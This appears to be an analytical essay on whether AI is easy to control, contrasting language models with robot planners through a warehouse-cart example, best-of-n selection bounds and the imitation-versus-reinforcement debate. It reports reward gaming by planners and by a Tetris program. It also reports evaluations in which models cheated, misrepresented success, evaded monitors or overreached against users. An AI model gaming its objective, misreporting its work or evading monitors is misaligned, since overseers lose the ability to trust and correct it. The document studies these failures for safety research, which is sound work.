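Belrose and Pope's most repeated point, as Byrnes (2023) observes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is that developers have access to a network's weights. They call networks "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Parents can shape a child only from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably well, whereas developers can calculate which changes to the weights would alter a behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that if a network were secretly planning a murder, gradient descent (the method that adjusts weights to improve the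 training score) would dismantle the circuitry involved and reuse it for something that scores better. Developers also choose all of the network's inputs, and can reset its memory and repeat a test.

### The same premises inside a planner

A predictor learns nothing about morality from sensor data. The planner can't learn values early either, because its objective is a formula that doesn't change as the predictor learns. Engineers could add a language model to judge the forecasts, and it would probably reject a plan that turns the camera and leaves the goods behind. But it can judge only the consequences that someone describes to it, and using it to judge every candidate plan would again favour the plans it misjudges.

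The premise about prediction fits a sensor predictor better than a chat model, because developers train a chat model further for approval and task success, whereas they can skip that step for a sensor predictor. But the premise stops holding for the whole system once engineers attach a planner.

Access is harder to assess, because developers can adjust every weight of a robot's predictor too. But no weight in the cart that bumped its camera post stores a plan to bump the post. The planner rebuilds that plan at each decision from an accurate forecast and a badly measured reward, so training the predictor to be more accurate would not remove it. Developers could train the predictor to give the bump a 0.3 chance of turning the camera, which would lower the bump's score from 9 to 2, but that forecast would be false. They would do better to correct the reward function, which takes no training.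 In that respect, a planner gives developers better access than a chat model does, once they know what is wrong.

It is also hard to know what is wrong with a trained network. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that gradient descent responds only to the training score. If an agent wants something else but understands that it has to score well for now, it will, and training has nothing to correct. The CoinRun agents weren't hiding anything, but they had the wrong goal and it didn't show in their training scores. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding them, and that research is closing it slowly.

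| Premise | Depends on | Chat model | Sensor predictor alone | Sensor predictor inside a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It absorbs human values | Human writing | Largely holds, though later training can weaken it | Fails | Fails, unless the planner must choose among human-like proposals |
| It can judge whether an act is wrong | Human writing | Holds for consequences that someone describes to it | Fails | Fails, unless engineers add a language model as judge |
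| Nobody rewarded it for outcomes | Prediction | Holds only for the early part of training | Holds | Holds for the predictor, fails for the system |
| Training can remove a harmful plan | Access | Holds if the plan lowers the training score | Holds, but there is rarely a plan to remove | Fails for plans that the search puts together; changing the objective can work |
| Developers can repeat a test exactly | Access | Holds | Holds | Holds in simulation, if the system isn't learning |
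| Developers control its inputs | Access | Holds in training, less once it uses tools | Holds in training | Fails in use, because its own actions change what it sees |

### Imitation or search

Byrnes finds many of the essay's claims plausible for future AI trained like today's language models. He complains that the essay doesn't mention this restriction, and that people who build quite different systems treat the essay as reassurance.

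Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI that does something difficult can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it searches for actions that bring about some result.

Language models imitate people unusually directly. A model that has learned to predict that the next letter is "a" then outputs "a". Because its predictions become its behaviour, it picks up people's habits along with their skills. Byrnes argues that brains work differently. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, but to skate they have to send commands to their own legs, and they do that only if they want to.

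A robot has the same gap between prediction and action, because a predicted camera frame isn't a motor command. A network that only predicts sensor readings needs something else to choose the commands, which in a planner is a search. Networks trained on recorded commands, such as imitation policies and world-action models, are exceptions. They can output the command they predict a person would give, much as a language model outputs the text it predicts a person would write.

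*Foom & Doom 2* uses a partly invented example to show how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. A model might have a $10^{-50}$ chance of writing a particular difficult proof before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Learning to predict text accounts for 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, and the later training accounts for the other eight.

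Byrnes concludes from this that language models are fairly mild because the people they imitate are, whereas reinforcement learning and search are ruthless by default. In the 2010s, for instance, a program that played Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it couldn't lose. A warehouse cart's planner is ruthless only in the sense that it ignores anything its objective leaves out.

Byrnes believes that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to inborn social drives, which he thinks might take hundreds of lines of code to write down, and nobody knows what that code would be. Belrose and Pope give more of the credit to upbringing. Byrnes compares this to saying that parents taught their child to grow a four-chambered heart. The planners in today's robots have neither inborn social drives nor an upbringing.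 If upbringing is the main reason people aren't ruthless, developers have reason to be confident, because they control far more of a network's experience than parents do of a child's, but if the main reason is inborn drives, someone has to discover them first.

### Replies to Byrnes

In a comment on Byrnes's 2023 post, written without Pope, Belrose denied that the arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. Belrose held that they require only that developers shape the AI by optimizing its weights directly, which developers could also do with Byrnes's brain-like systems. Byrnes had objected that a system that keeps learning after release is no longer the one developers tested. Belrose replied that developers could test the learning too, by letting the system learn in several environments and checking the results. Continued learning is less stable, but the instability damages skill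 as well as good behaviour. A pessimist therefore has to explain why it would damage good behaviour much more, and in ways nobody would notice.

This is a good reply about what developers can do. They could let a copy of the cart's predictor learn for a simulated month and then check which routes the planner picks. But the simulation has to include the opportunity for misbehavior. If the simulated warehouse had no camera post, the test would reveal nothing about the bump.

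Other readers doubt that the line between imitation and search is so sharp. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one points out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither copying nor pursuing a result. Another suggestion there is to keep training a model's character while it learns everything else, and one commenter puts the chance that this yields well-behaved AI above 50%. Byrnes responds that an AI that continues to invent new things needs some standard for which ideas to keep. He thinks that standard amounts to an objective whose influence will grow until little of the original imitation is left.

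Measuring the contribution of imitation in doublings also drew criticism. A commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) notes that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has nothing to do with safety, while a model's goals may take very little information to specify. Byrnes agrees about the pastry but not about the goals. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, which becomes a human-like goal once the model can use tools. The commenter's point still applies to planners, because one minus sign in front of the reward reverses everything a planner does. Counting information therefore can't show whether a system is safe.

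### Video of people

Some robot models, such as DreamDojo, learn from thousands of hours of video of people, but this need not give a sensor predictor human values. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of someone without social instincts who sees Ahmed queue for a few minutes and get ice cream. In Byrnes's terms, they learn only "is" (what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to) and no "ought", so watching him doesn't make them want to queue unless they already like ice cream.

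Suppose the warehouse closes the wet route, and two workers are standing on the dry one. The cart can wait for them to finish, which adds two steps, or drive straight at them. Its predictor has watched plenty of warehouse video and correctly forecasts that people jump out of the way. Under the original reward function, the plans score

$$\text{wait: } 0.99 \times 10 - 6 = 3.9 \qquad\qquad \text{drive at them: } 0.99 \times 10 - 4 = 5.9$$

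If the predictor had been less accurate about how people react, it might have forecast a collision and a failed delivery, and the cart would have waited. Training on the video made the cart worse to be around because it improved those forecasts without giving the planner a penalty for frightening people. If the designers added that penalty, the same forecasts would be valuable because the planner could use them to predict when a plan would frighten someone.

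### Planners that choose among human-like proposals

Human habits can limit a planner if they determine which plans it compares. Suppose people drive the cart by remote control for some months, and the designers train a policy to imitate them. For each trip, the planner samples $n$ plans from the policy, uses the world model to predict their results, and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. This is called best-of-$n$ selection.

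It has a simple guarantee. The planner can't choose a plan unless it is among the proposals, so selection can multiply the probability of any plan by at most $n$. The usual summary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of that multiplier over the plans chosen:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's possible plans that have lower predicted reward than the chosen plan. If there are no ties, selection multiplies the chosen plan's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that factor is exactly the right-hand side. With 100 proposals, it is about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

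Say the human drivers bumped the camera post on one trip in 10,000. An unrestricted planner that finds the bump will choose it every time. A restricted one can choose it only when the policy happens to propose it:

| Proposals | Divergence, at most (nats) | Chance that a one-in-10,000 plan is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |

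So with 100 proposals, the cart makes a real delivery on about 99 trips in 100, apart from ordinary failures, even though its reward function is still wrong. This is the clearest way for an optimistic premise about language models to carry over to a planner. DreamDojo's planner is similarly restricted. It picks from five proposals, one from each of five policy versions, so it can make any movement at most five times as likely as it is on average across those versions. TD-MPC2 isn't restricted this way, because its search generates most of the sequences it compares.

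The protection works only against actions that people very rarely take. If the human drivers passed too close to a worker on one trip in 100, then a set of 100 proposals will include at least one such trip about 63% of the time. If passing that close also saves time, the planner will tend to choose that trip, and the cart will pass too close to workers far more often than the drivers did.

It also weakens when the planner chooses step by step. For example, a trick might take five steps, each of which the imitating policy proposes 1% of the time. If the planner draws 100 complete plans per trip, the whole trick appears on about one trip in 100 million. But if it draws 100 new proposals at every step and can tell which ones lead towards the trick, it finds each step 63% of the time and completes the trick on about 10% of trips. Over the five steps, its divergence from the imitating policy adds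 up to as much as 18 nats. Much the same happens if developers retrain the policy on the planner's choices, as MuZero's developers do, because the next round of selection then starts from a policy that is already less human.

Chat models get similar protection from a penalty on the same divergence, which keeps them close to the text predictor they started as. *Foom & Doom 2* describes training on human preferences as "a gentle thumb on the scale". If the training pushes much harder, the model finds nonsense that the learned reward rates highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. Byrnes doubts that such gentle training can work for systems that have to learn everything by reinforcement, since they would never get beyond "writhing around". That seems right for the fusion controller, which has no human demonstrations to imitate because nobody has steered a plasma by hand every 25 milliseconds.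 The problem is smaller for a robot arm or a car, where the imitating policy is already fairly competent.

### Is the contrast narrowing?

Developers now give language models a lot of reinforcement learning. Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* cites a guess that it takes up 20% of training compute, and he wouldn't be surprised if the share were more than half. He still thinks the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. Text gives a model something to learn at every word, while a reward gives it only one score for a long attempt, so even half the compute might supply only about 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, although rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep it readable.

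The role of reinforcement learning in language models is disputed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual set-up, which treats the text so far as the state and each new word as the action, makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement-learning methods. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* keeps LeCun's image of prediction as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, but allows that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of compute for agents than the image suggests. Under either description, this training still selects behaviour for its results.

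Byrnes expects that selection to dilute, at an unknown rate, whatever niceness the model got from people. Even imitation alone didn't guarantee niceness. He cites Microsoft's 2023 chatbot "Sydney", which he says was trained without reinforcement learning and misbehaved badly, though in a recognizably human way. He would expect reinforcement learning to lead to cheating for a better score instead.

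In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text under clear rules. All five models tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% and of evading monitors in about another 2%. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases where agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

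These figures show that language-model agents now sometimes do what the cart did with its camera. They don't show how much of this behavior comes from reinforcement learning, because models could also have learned it from the many examples of cheating in human text. A fair test would give the same tasks to one model before and after that training. METR's list of incidents can't be turned into a rate, and the cybersecurity tests may offer more opportunity to cheat than ordinary work does.

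Planners and language models still differ greatly. A planner takes a shortcut whenever it finds one that scores higher, so the cart would bump the post on every trip. GPT-5.4 cheated on about one run in seven. It may have found no way to cheat in some of the other runs, but cheating is even rarer in ordinary programming work, which is hard to explain if the model is only maximizing its score.

Robots are becoming more like language models, since designs such as Dreamer 4 and world-action models start by learning from recordings of people. Developers can measure how far reward training has moved these policies from the people they first imitated, using the same divergence as for best-of-$n$. They can't do this for a planner that generates its own candidates, because it didn't start by imitating people.
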